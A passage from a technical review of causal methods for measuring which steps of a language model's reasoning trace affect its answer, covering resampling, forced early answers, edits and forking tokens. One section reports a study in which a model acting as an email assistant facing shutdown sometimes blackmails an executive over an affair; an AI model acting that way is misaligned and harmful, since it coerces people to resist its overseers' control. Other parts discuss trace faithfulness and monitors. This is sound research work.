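The assumption about the logged history can fail too. Agents on long tasks often compress their earlier text into a summary to save space. The model then continues from the summary, so replaying the original log starts it from a different state. He et al. treat this as a failure of identification rather than a small approximation error.

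Some models do part of their reasoning in hidden vectors instead of words, so the written text does not determine their state. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought (2026)* intervenes on such models by replacing the vector at one step and letting the change propagate through later steps. The argument about exact prefixes still works if the prefix includes the vectors, but applying it then requires access to the model's internals.

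Few papers explicitly treat the steps of a reasoning trace as time-varying treatments. He et al. come close, but the steps they study are an agent's actions. *STATe-of-Thoughts*, which builds arguments from a menu of reasoning actions, names "sequential confounding" as an obstacle because each choice of action depends on earlier ones. It reports only associations. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, treat the sentences of a text as a sequence of treatments, but the outcome is a human reader's opinion. Anyone who wants the full correspondence has to combine the statistics of treatments over time with the experiments on resampled traces.

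### Comparing finished traces

A cheaper method is to collect many finished traces and see whether those that contain a certain step do better. In the plan-and-check example, this gives the wrong effect for the check:

| Traces | Share with a plan | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model chose to check | 25% | 0.825 |
| Model chose not to check | 75% | 0.575 |
| Researcher makes every trace check | 50% | 0.85 |
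| Researcher bars every trace from checking | 50% | 0.45 |

The raw difference is 0.825 − 0.575 = 0.25, but the causal effect is 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40. The raw difference understates the effect of checking because the model mostly checks unplanned traces, which are less likely to succeed to begin with.

Lok, Gill and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating the causal effect of a time-varying treatment on time-to-event*, show where the two calculations part ways. With $l$ for whether the trace has a plan and $a$ for whether it has a check, they are

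$$E[Y \mid A = a] = \sum_l E[Y \mid l, a]\,P(l \mid a) \qquad E[Y^{a}] = \sum_l E[Y \mid l, a]\,P(l)$$

The formulas differ only in the last factor. Observing a check lowers the probability that the trace had a plan from 50 percent to 25 percent, but inserting a check leaves it at 50 percent, because the model has already planned or not planned by then.

The bias can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose unplanned traces with a check succeeded 60 percent of the time instead of 80, and the model checked 5 percent of its planned traces and 95 percent of its unplanned ones. Checked traces would succeed 61.5 percent of the time and unchecked traces 67.5 percent. Checks would look harmful, although a check raises success by 20 percentage points after a plan and by 40 without one.

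*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts words that signal backtracking and finds fewer of them in correct traces than in incorrect ones, for every model and benchmark it covers. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) cites a similar finding that traces in which the model changes strategy midway are less accurate, and classes it as correlational. Both patterns could mean that backtracking lowers accuracy, or only that models backtrack mainly when they are already likely to fail.

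*Don't Overthink it* also compares traces of similar length, but this doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking. Backtracking makes a trace longer, so the comparison adjusts for something the backtracking caused, much as the HIV regressions adjusted for a test result that the drug had changed.

Associations can also make a step look much more important than it is. In their study of résumé screening, Macar and colleagues mention the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", which appears with a negative decision 99 percent of the time. Its causal effect is minuscule because the earlier text has already settled the decision when the model writes it.

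Adjusting for the prefix fixes this in the invented example, where comparing planned traces with planned ones and unplanned with unplanned, then averaging the two differences, gives 0.40. This is rarely possible with real traces, because their prefixes are hundreds or thousands of tokens long and two independently written traces almost never share one. Adjusting for a rough label instead, such as the topic or the number of steps so far, leaves out most of what the model was responding to. Resampling avoids this problem by producing as many traces with the same prefix as the researcher's compute budget allows. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* describes cutting a trace and sampling continuations as "the standard counterfactual tool" for interpreting chains of thought.

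### One meaning, many wordings

Consistency is easy to satisfy for an exact sentence. A model's probabilities depend on the tokens in its context, not on who wrote them, so a pasted sentence and a sampled copy of it lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows. If a model reacts oddly to an inserted sentence, it is because the words are unusual at that point, not because someone pasted them. However, software may split pasted text into different tokens from the ones the model sampled, so it is safer to store the tokens than the text.

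*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) tests whether the format of a written theory changes the program that a model builds from it. Each of its two formats is a fixed template, byte-for-byte identical in every trial, so each format corresponds to exactly one intervention. The study also sends every request as a separate call with no shared memory, which prevents one trial from affecting another.

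Researchers who study reasoning rarely care about one exact sentence, though. They want to know what a check contributes, or a plan, whatever its wording. "Check" then resembles "chemotherapy" in the cancer trial. If $w$ is a wording and $Q(s,w)$ is the success rate after the prefix $s$ and that wording, the success rate after a step with meaning $a$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid s,\ \text{meaning } a)\; Q(s,w)$$

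Suppose that a model succeeds 90 percent of the time after a check that names a specific possible error, 60 percent after a vague check, and 70 percent with no check. If 80 percent of the model's checks are specific, the success rate with checking is 84 percent, 14 points higher than without it. If only 20 percent are specific, the rate is 66 percent, and checking appears to do harm. Both results are correct, but they average over different mixtures of specific and vague checks.

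One remedy is to define the treatment as a random draw from the wordings the model would use to express this meaning after this prefix. This is a single, well-defined intervention, and a researcher can carry it out by resampling the step and keeping the draws with the right meaning. A handwritten check instead estimates the effect of one wording, which the model might never choose.

Resampling also requires a way to decide which sentences share a meaning. Macar and colleagues convert each sentence to an embedding and measure the cosine similarity between embeddings. They count a replacement as different if its similarity to the original falls below the median. Because this cutoff is relative, whether a step counts as different depends partly on which sentences are included in the comparison.

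Filtering the replacement in this way does not introduce confounding, because the model draws the replacement at random given the prefix and the researcher sorts rollouts only by that draw. Sorting by later text, however, can bias the comparison. Even without confounding, the result is hard to interpret, because replacements that differ in meaning usually differ in other ways too.

Suppose a check leads to success 80 percent of the time. When the model writes something else instead, it keeps calculating in 70 percent of cases and succeeds in 80 percent of those. In the other 30 percent, it answers immediately and succeeds only 40 percent of the time. The replacements succeed 68 percent of the time on average, so the check's estimated effect is 0.12. That difference comes entirely from the rollouts that answered too soon, because the check does no better than further calculation.

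Nakamura and Imai's rule for deciding what belongs to a treatment, which they call sequential separability, requires that one can change a segment's treatment feature while holding its other relevant features fixed. They reanalyse an experiment in which people read short texts about the 2019 Hong Kong protests and rated their support for the protesters. One treatment feature is whether a sentence mentions an existing American commitment to Hong Kong. A writer can add or drop that argument without changing the surrounding text.

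Changing a passage's ideological orientation, by contrast, necessarily changes its rhetoric and content. Nakamura and Imai advise defining the treatment broadly enough to include whatever must change with it. For a reasoning trace, "this calculation instead of that one" probably passes the test, but "confidence" or "carefulness" probably does not, since a model can hardly become more careful without also writing different mathematics.

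### Steps the model almost always writes

Resampling can compare a step only with alternatives that appear in the rollouts. If a model writes a step 99 percent of the time, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 rollouts will contain no alternative. Positivity still holds, because the alternatives have nonzero probability, but the rollouts provide almost no information about the comparison. Top-p sampling can violate positivity because it sets the probability of the least likely tokens to zero, so some alternatives never appear, however many rollouts a researcher runs.

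He and colleagues found that their coding agents' next action varied from replay to replay at some points and was effectively fixed at others. They therefore measure positivity at each point instead of assuming it. They compare the replays where actions vary, and elsewhere they substitute a different action and run the agent from there.

Substitution always works mechanically, because a language model assigns probabilities to continuations of any text whatsoever, and rollouts estimate the new success rate without bias. As with any handwritten step, though, the model may not treat the text as it would treat its own. (Experiments with implausible edits suggest that the difference can be large.)

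Nakamura and Imai suggest a gentler intervention. Rather than forcing a feature to be present or absent, they shift the odds that it appears. If the feature has probability $p$, the new probability is

$$q = \frac{\delta p}{\delta p + 1 - p}$$

where $\delta$ is the factor by which the odds change. Take a step with a probability of 0.99, followed by certain success, where any other step leads to success 10 percent of the time. Cutting the odds to a tenth lowers the step's probability to about 0.91 and the overall success rate from 0.991 to about 0.917. The researcher still needs some rollouts with the alternative, but they now carry a weight of only 9 percent, so an error in their success rate does less damage. The cost is a less direct question. The result says what would happen if the model wrote the step somewhat less often, not what would happen without it.

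Positivity also becomes harder to satisfy as decisions accumulate. Poulos (2026), in *Doubly-robust causal inference for multi-valued treatment regimes with recurrent neural networks*, notes that with several treatments and many time points, the probability of some treatment sequences can fall close to zero. Estimating a step's total effect largely avoids this problem because it requires an alternative at only one point, after which the model generates the remaining steps as it normally would.

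An estimand that restricts every later step can also leave too few usable rollouts. If a model has a 30 percent chance of writing a check at each of the next 20 steps, only about one rollout in 1,250 would contain no check, and an estimate of how the model performs without checks would rest on those rollouts alone.

### Models that hide the trace

All of this assumes that the researcher can read the trace, cut it at a chosen point and make the model continue. This is routine with an open model, usually by prefilling, which places text at the start of the model's reply. But the company behind a closed model may hide the trace, show only a summary, or reject any request that supplies the beginning of the reasoning.

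Sequential exchangeability fails when a summary replaces the exact prefix. Many traces can share one summary, and the details it omits are hidden confounders because they can influence both the next step and the answer. Pasting a partial trace into the user's message doesn't solve the problem either, because the model then treats it as part of the question and starts reasoning from the beginning.

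If a researcher can see the model's trace but cannot supply a prefix for it to continue, they can still ask the same question many times. They can then validly compare different opening steps, because each follows the same prefix, the question itself. For any later step, they can only compare finished traces, whose earlier steps may differ.

Outsiders can still randomise what they control. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that call outside software, for example to change a customer's order in a simulated shop. Each time the agent proposes a call, a coin flip determines whether the call is reviewed before it runs. Sequential exchangeability holds because the review is randomised, so the method needs only the recorded interactions, coin flips and outcomes, without replays or access to the model's internal state.

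The coin flips also let Sawarni and colleagues estimate two effects of a single review from the same runs, one with later reviews still decided by coin flip and one with no later reviews. The second estimate requires extra modelling assumptions because few runs go on for long without a review. In the simulated shop, they estimate that reviews improve the agent's success on several kinds of order. But the treatment is the review, which comes from outside the model, so the experiment can show whether checking a cancellation before it goes through helps the customer, but not which sentence of a hidden trace led the agent to propose the cancellation.

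## Experiments that cut short or edit the reasoning

Resampling a long trace takes a lot of compute because each rollout may run to thousands of tokens. Researchers can use less compute by stopping the model partway and making it answer, or by changing the text of a step and checking whether the answer changes. Both methods are simpler than resampling, but they often put the model in a situation it would rarely reach on its own.

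### Early answers, mistakes and paraphrases

Many later studies build on the designs that Lanham, Chen and colleagues used in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The team tested a model with 175 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from eight collections, ranging from school science to algebra word problems. They sampled 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is much shorter than the traces of recent reasoning models.

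In the early-answering experiment, the model had to answer after zero sentences of its reasoning trace, after one sentence, after two, and so on. Each early answer was compared with the answer the model gave after the full trace. The summary measure, the area over the curve, is roughly the average share of early answers that differ from the final one. It is zero if the model gives the same answer wherever the trace is cut.

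In another experiment, a second model rewrote one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question says that 30 percent of all Huhulians own a TV, that 24 percent of those owners have at least four, and asks what share of all Huhulians have at least four. The model had correctly answered 7.2 percent. When the second model changed 24 to 20, the original model calculated 6 percent, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67 percent. (The correct option was in fact slightly closer to 6.)

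| Task | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy change from reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on each of the three sets of school-science questions. Greater influence on the answer did not mean a larger gain in accuracy. The logic traces had the second-largest influence but barely improved accuracy, and the text-completion traces reduced it.

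Added mistakes scored higher than early answering on all eight tasks. One reason may be that the model could respond to a mistake in everything it wrote afterwards, so this design captures a total effect. But part of the difference is probably sampling noise. Lanham and colleagues compared the original answer with one from a freshly sampled continuation, and some of these answers would have differed even without the mistake. Sampling new continuations from the unedited sentence would measure how often this happens.

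They also tested whether the exact wording mattered. A model that could not see the question paraphrased the opening sentences of a trace, and the original model continued from the paraphrase. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task. This weakly supports treating all sentences with the same meaning as one treatment, but an unchanged average could hide some questions that the paraphrase helped and others that it hurt.

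On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suspect that the larger model could often answer confidently without the reasoning.

### Demanding an answer after every sentence

Recent reasoning models write a special marker when they finish reasoning and begin their answer. A researcher can insert this marker early. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) does so after every step, adds the first words of an answer, and lets the model complete it. This produces a series of answers $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer with no reasoning.

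Bogdan and colleagues turned this procedure into a score for each sentence. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. After every sentence, they interrupted the model, supplied the words that introduce a final answer, and sampled 100 answers. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers just before it and the answers just after it:

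$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions and $a$ runs over the possible answers. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and about 0.51 if $P$ splits evenly between two answers and $Q$ splits 90 to 10.

Sentences that carry out calculations had the highest forced-answer importance. When Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue and measured counterfactual importance instead, plans and expressions of doubt came out ahead. An invented example shows how the same trace can produce both results:

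| Text so far | Correct if forced to answer now | Correct if left to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 5% | 30% |
| Question and plan | 5% | 90% |
| Question, plan and calculation | 95% | 95% |

Forced answering gives the plan 0 points and the calculation 90. Free continuation gives the plan 60 points and the calculation 5, because a model with a good plan will almost certainly do the calculation. Forcing an answer prevents any later steps, so it measures a step's direct effect and misses what the step contributes by leading the model to write something useful later.

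Bogdan and colleagues found a real case in a problem that asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's early reasoning points to an answer of 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. At sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Rollouts that start just after this sentence are much more likely to reach the correct answer than rollouts that start just before it.

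Forced answering misses the importance of sentence 13. The model doesn't finish the decimal conversion, which gives 419,430, until around sentence 33, and it needs several more sentences to get from there to 19. If a researcher demands an answer right after sentence 13, the model has written out only the argument for 20.

Forced answering is better suited to finding when an answer becomes available. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used it on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They compared it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from the model's activations, and with a monitor, a second language model that judged whether the trace so far had indicated an answer.

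On MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly require recall, forced answers and the probe predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. This contrast was sharp for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80 percent on the recall questions and 30 percent on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

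*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) measured the probability of the answer at the end of each reasoning step. It found that models typically shift from short-lived guesses to a stable, confident answer well before the reasoning ends, often within a single step. The steps after this commitment boundary leave the probability of the final answer unchanged. Ending the reasoning there shortened traces by up to 55 percent with a negligible effect on performance.

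These results are good evidence that many late steps could be removed without changing the answer. They provide much less evidence about the steps before the boundary, since a plan like sentence 13 can decide the outcome without changing the forced answer.

Interrupting the reasoning may also cause errors. Boppana and colleagues repeated their comparison on smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and found that forced answers improved relative to the probe as model size increased. They suggest the forcing prompt may be the cause because it is off-policy, meaning the model would not have written it at that point. If so, a wrong forced answer from a small model doesn't always mean the answer was unavailable to it.

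### Changing the numbers in a step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues, who developed the score in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, combine forced answering with edits. They add a random nonzero offset between −3 and 3 to each number in a step, or delete the step if it contains no numbers. They then use the words "The final result is" to prompt the model to answer.

The score averages the effect over intact and altered earlier steps because a step can contribute in two ways. It may be one of several steps that the answer needs, in which case changing it alone will change the answer. Or it may be one of two steps that would each be enough, such as a calculation and a later check of it. Changing only the check then has no effect, because the calculation still supports the answer. Altering the earlier steps as well reveals this second kind of contribution. In symbols, the score is

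$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

TTS stands for True-Thinking Score, $y^*$ is the model's original answer, $s$ is the step, $C$ is the text before it, and a prime marks the altered version. Suppose a step checks an earlier calculation. With the calculation intact, the model's confidence in $y^*$ stays at 0.95 when the check is altered. With the calculation altered, confidence is 0.60 if the check is intact and 0.10 if it is altered too. The check's TTS is then (0 + 0.50)/2 = 0.25, although a test with only the intact context would have scored it zero.

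Zhao and colleagues call a step with little causal effect "decorative". Their paper now covers eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, on four sets of mathematics problems and one of commonsense questions. On MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, these shares of steps scored 0.005 or less:

| Model | Steps scoring 0.005 or less |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | Nearly 60% |
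| Kimi-K2.6 | About 35% |
| Nemotron3-Super-120B | Nearly 30% |

On AIME competition problems, the reasoning steps of a 7-billion-parameter model scored about 0.03 on average, and only 2.3 percent scored above 0.7. Around 12 percent of the model's self-checks scored below 0.005.

Most of the low-scoring steps in the MATH experiment were calculations, which seems to contradict the finding that calculations have the highest forced-answer importance. But calculations were also the most common kind of sentence in Bogdan and colleagues' traces, making up about a third of the total. A few calculations may affect the answer greatly while most have no effect.

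One low-scoring passage comes from a problem about cutting the corners off a square to make an octagon. The model works out a side length of about 4.142 inches and rounds it to 4.14. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute", repeats the calculation with more decimal places, and gets 4.14 again. Every step of this check scores below 0.005. The check plausibly added nothing, although there was no way to tell beforehand.

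The score also has some practical support. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces preserved most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. A smaller Nemotron model, fine-tuned on 300 traces pruned this way, used an average of 488 tokens on MATH problems instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88 percent.

Experiments on the models' internal activations support the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues took the average difference in activations between high-scoring and zero-scoring steps and added it to the activations of altered steps that a model had ignored. This made a 7-billion-parameter model switch from a right answer to a wrong one in about half of the cases, compared with at most 4 percent for a random change of the same size. The reverse test, which tried to make models disregard a harmful step, gave less clear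 results because random changes also worked fairly often. In one case, they worked 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.2 percent for the reversed difference.

So the score seems to measure a real aspect of how a model uses text already in its context. But the experiment doesn't justify calling low-scoring steps "decorative", because forcing an answer early leaves out how a plan affects the answer through later steps. Whether low scores make a trace unfaithful is a separate question.

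The edits can also be much less subtle than "small offsets" suggests. In one trigonometry problem, a model had already simplified an expression to cot *x* and was checking the result. The offsets turned a 1 into a 4 and a sine squared into a sine to the fifth power. The model's confidence in cot *x* changed by less than a hundred-billionth. The model may never have used the check, or it may have ignored the altered version because the errors were so obvious.

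### Copying an answer from the text

Editing experiments have another weakness when the reasoning states its own answer. If the last line is "The answer is 24" and a researcher changes it to 25, the model may copy the new number. The last line will then look like the most important step, even though the model worked out the answer in earlier steps.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this on the worked solutions that come with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. He corrupted the first, middle or last third of each solution by swapping operations and adding one to the numbers, then gave the solution to a model and asked for the answer. With Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, corrupting the last third cut accuracy from 97 to 21 percent, while corrupting either of the other thirds did not lower it. When Garcia removed the line that states the answer, corrupting the last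 third cut accuracy only from 96 to 92 percent.

He then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, with these results for the same model:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Corrupting the reasoning lowers the score by only 5 points if the answer line is correct, while a wrong answer line lowers it by 60 points even when all of the reasoning is sound. The effect of a wrong answer line depends heavily on model size. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong line's answer every time in one version of the test, but Qwen 2.5-32B did so only 1 percent of the time in another version.

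This complicates interpreting any method that edits numbers and then asks for an answer. Zhao and colleagues report that later steps tend to score higher, and models also tend to state their answers in later steps. To avoid a similar problem, Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning of each trace. The final steps nearly always state the answer, so a paraphrase of the whole trace would still have contained it.

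Corruption tests can still detect when a model depends on its reasoning, provided the text doesn't state the answer. On a set of synthetic problems whose solutions define the key quantities early and never restate the answer, corrupting the first third of the solution cut the accuracy of another small model, Phi-3-mini, from 80 to 3 percent, while corrupting the last third cut it only to 70 percent.

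Garcia's models were reading finished solutions rather than writing them. When he let models write their own reasoning, they settled on an answer early less than 5 percent of the time. A model may well need a calculation to find the answer but not use that calculation once the answer is written.

### Sentences the model would and would not have written

Most of these edits are off-policy. Macar and colleagues tested whether this matters by inserting sentences with similar meanings from different sources. In their main scenario, the model is an email assistant at a company that plans to shut it down. It reads emails showing that the executive in charge of the shutdown is having an affair, and it sometimes resorts to blackmail. The inserted sentences might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt, raising ethical concerns or suggesting a pause.

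Some of the sentences were handwritten, some came from another model's traces, and some came from the same model's other traces. For the on-policy version, Macar and colleagues had the model write many candidate sentences at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning. They then classified what happened in the text immediately afterwards. The model could carry on as if nothing had been inserted, acknowledge the sentence without changing course, or change its plan. The table gives the share of insertions with no effect, in the blackmail scenario, a similar one about whistleblowing, and problems from MATH:

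| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model's trace | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as resampled ones. It ignored sentences from its own other traces at least as often as those from a different model, so a sentence's fit with its context seems to matter, not its source. For example, after discussing whether someone else could use the executive's passcode, the model wrote the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" and turned to a different plan. After the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this", it went on discussing the executive's keycard.

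Resampled sentences changed the model's plan in 67.4 percent of cases, compared with 62.0 to 64.7 percent for the other insertions. This local difference is smaller than it first appears, because most of it came from sentences that the model acknowledged and then set aside. The effect on the final decision was clearer. Off-policy insertions mostly left the rate of blackmail nearly unchanged, while some resampled insertions eliminated it.

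On MATH, the order reversed for handwritten text: the model ignored it only 9.2 percent of the time, against 32.3 percent for resampled text. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Another possible reason is that models constantly express doubt when they do mathematics and often carry on regardless, so a sentence of doubt in the model's own style is not unusual. A blunt handwritten objection may be harder to ignore. Even so, resampled sentences had the highest average effect, 3.84 on a 0 to 5 scale, compared with 3.49 for handwritten ones. This scale measures how much the nearby text changed in meaning, and a large change there need not alter the answer.

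Positivity violations help explain both results, because a handwritten sentence may have almost no chance of occurring after a given prefix. The effect of such a sentence is the right one to study for steering a model by editing its reasoning, but it doesn't show what the model's own doubts contribute. Using it to estimate the effect of the model's own text can produce errors in either direction. The model ignored handwritten text more often than its own in the blackmail scenario and less often on MATH, so no general factor could correct these errors.

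Resampling has the opposite limitation, because it can supply a sentence of doubt only where the model has a reasonable chance of doubting, and those may be the places where doubt is most likely to change its answer. The MATH results suggest that suitable sentences were scarce, since the average effect of resampled sentences has a standard error of 0.06, against 0.02 for each of the other sources. If the individual scores were about equally spread out, there were roughly a ninth as many resampled insertions as insertions from each other source. Part of the difference between on-policy and off-policy text could therefore come from where the sentences were inserted rather than how they were written. Ruling this out would require comparing the sources only at positions where resampling had produced a suitable sentence.

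## Experiments that resample one step

In a resampling experiment, the model generates both the replacement step and everything after it, so the replacement is on-policy and later steps can depend on it.

### The procedure

The experiments differ in detail, but most follow the same outline:

1. Generate a trace and split it into steps $S_1, \dots, S_M$. Bogdan and colleagues split after each sentence, and Du and colleagues at each blank line.
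2. Cut the trace just before $S_i$ and discard the rest.
3. Sample rollouts from the prefix that remains. Each one starts with a replacement $T_i$, which may or may not resemble $S_i$, and runs through to a final answer.
4. Put $S_i$ back and sample the same number of rollouts from the longer prefix.
5. Extract the final answers and calculate how often each answer occurs in the two sets.
6. Compare the two sets, either by subtracting one success rate from the other or by measuring the distance between the answer distributions.

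The rollouts that keep $S_i$ start from the same prefix as the rollouts that replace $S_{i+1}$, so one batch at each position is enough for both comparisons. But if a shared batch happens to succeed unusually often, the step before it looks too helpful and the step after it looks too harmful.

Even with shared batches, resampling takes a lot of compute. A trace of 144 sentences, the average in Bogdan and colleagues' data, needs about 14,400 rollouts at 100 per sentence. If the average rollout is half as long as a full trace, that is roughly 30 million tokens per trace.

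Some experiments change the third stage. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) tests ten questions, replacing the step with a corrupted or incompatible alternative and letting the model continue. A step scores highly if corrupting it often turns a success into a failure. Because the replacement is off-policy, the score measures how well the model recovers from a planted error.

### Forking tokens

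Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled at every token. They tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that writes out steps when prompted to, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. For each question, they generated one response by greedy decoding. At every position, they took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5 percent, sampled 30 continuations after each, and used a second model to extract the final answers.

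Let $x_{<t}$ be the text before position $t$, and let $o_{t,w}$ be the distribution of final answers when the model writes token $w$ there. The overall distribution at that position is

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

This gives a better view of unlikely tokens than ordinary resampling does. Among 100 ordinary rollouts, a token with a probability of 5 percent would appear only about five times. Here it gets as many continuations as the likeliest token, and the formula scales its contribution back down to 5 percent. (The paper also describes weighting each continuation by its own probability. Taken literally, that would favour likely continuations twice, because sampling already favours them.)

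A token is a forking token if replacing it with a probable alternative greatly changes the distribution of answers. In one example, a question requires several facts about films, and the correct answer is Robin Tunney. This is the model's most common answer until the 34th token, where it has to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972. It writes "Mia", and from then on almost all rollouts answer Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. If it writes "Robin" instead, most rollouts answer Robin Tunney.

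In a physics question, the model writes an equation that gives the correct answer, 8.9 metres per second squared, but then states the result as 9.8, the familiar figure for gravity on Earth. The first digit determines the answer, and the model had a 54 percent chance of writing 9 and a 29 percent chance of writing 8.

Those forks are easy to understand because the token states a fact or a result. At other forks, the token looks trivial. In a word problem about weekly consumption, the most common final answer is $3,528 if the model opens a parenthesis at one point and $504 if it writes "by". Both are wrong, although the right answer, 21, was the most common at the start of the response.

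Bigelow and colleagues used two methods to measure how common forks are. First, they tested each response for abrupt changes in $o_t$. Second, at each position, they added up the probabilities of the alternative tokens that would greatly change the answer distribution. They used these sums to estimate the chance of generating the whole response without sampling any of those tokens.

| Task | Responses with an abrupt change | Average chance of avoiding every fork |
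|---|---|---|
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K (school-level word problems) | 27% | 0.18 |
| StoryCloze (writing a short story) | 7% | 0.27 |
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 0.20 |

The coin problems have no abrupt changes, yet the model has only a 20 percent chance of avoiding every fork. Both can be true because the measure of abrupt changes follows the path the model took, while the measure of forks counts branches it could have taken. Small risks also accumulate, so a 1 percent chance of a fork at each of 150 tokens leaves about a 22 percent chance of avoiding them all.

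Some of these forks may be noise, since 30 continuations give only a rough estimate of each distribution. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) sampled 200 to 1,000 continuations per position from two other models. Most of the change in the distribution from token to token disappeared, but a few sharp forks remained. Forks are therefore real, but the table probably makes them look more common than they are.

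Uncertainty about the next token is a poor guide to where forks occur, though measuring it takes much less compute than resampling. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives the example of a long trace from OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, an open reasoning model. Six of the ten positions selected for high token uncertainty came near the end, where the model was choosing between wordings and every rollout already reached the right answer. The success rate changed most in the first quarter of the trace, swinging between 62 and 100 percent as the model repeatedly set up, botched and repaired a calculation. This is one trace chosen as an illustration, with 16 rollouts per position, but it shows how selecting positions by token uncertainty can miss forks.

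### Replacements that differ in meaning

Reasoning models write much longer traces than GPT-3.5 and often correct themselves, so a single bad token may do less damage. Bogdan and colleagues resampled individual sentences in one such model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using the same 20 traces as in their forced-answer experiment. The traces covered ten problems taken from a trial run on 1,000 MATH problems, with ten attempts at each. The model solved each of the ten between 25 and 75 percent of the time. They excluded sentences that came after more than 98 percent of rollouts agreed on an answer.

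Let $A_i$ be the final answer of a rollout that keeps $S_i$, and $A'_i$ the final answer of one that starts with a replacement $T_i$. Their simpler measure, resampling importance, is the divergence between the two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_i)\;\|\;p(A_i)\,\big]$$

Counterfactual importance uses only the replacements that differ in meaning:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_i \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_i)\,\big]$$

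The symbol $\not\approx$ means that the cosine similarity between the two sentences' embeddings is below 0.8, the median for all pairs of original and resampled sentences in the data.

The filter can make an enormous difference. Suppose that the model has a 90 percent chance of writing a particular step, and that the answers come out like this:

| Rollouts | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the step | 95% | 5% |
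| Replace the step with anything | 89% | 11% |
| Replace the step with a different meaning | 35% | 65% |

The step's resampling importance is 0.03, but its counterfactual importance, which filters out replacements that repeat the original step, is 1.32. Without the filter, nine in ten replacements are repeats, which obscures the step's effect.

Bogdan and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the sentences into eight types. Plans and expressions of doubt, which include decisions to backtrack, had the highest average counterfactual importance. Recalled facts and calculations scored lower. Sentences that set up the problem, nearly all of them close to the start, scored moderately high. Self-checks scored low, and statements of the final answer scored lowest. In a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, plans and expressions of doubt also scored higher than recalled facts and calculations on the same ten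 problems.

### Why forced answers rank the steps differently

When the same researchers forced the model to answer after each sentence, calculations ranked first, because the model had no chance to carry out a plan before answering. The resampling data support the other half of the explanation, that the model would usually have done the calculation anyway.

When Bogdan and colleagues resampled a calculation, the replacement was usually another calculation and relatively rarely differed in meaning. Resampling a plan or an expression of doubt changed the meaning much more often, and the replacement for a plan was often another kind of sentence. The earlier text largely determines what the model will calculate next but leaves open which approach it will take.

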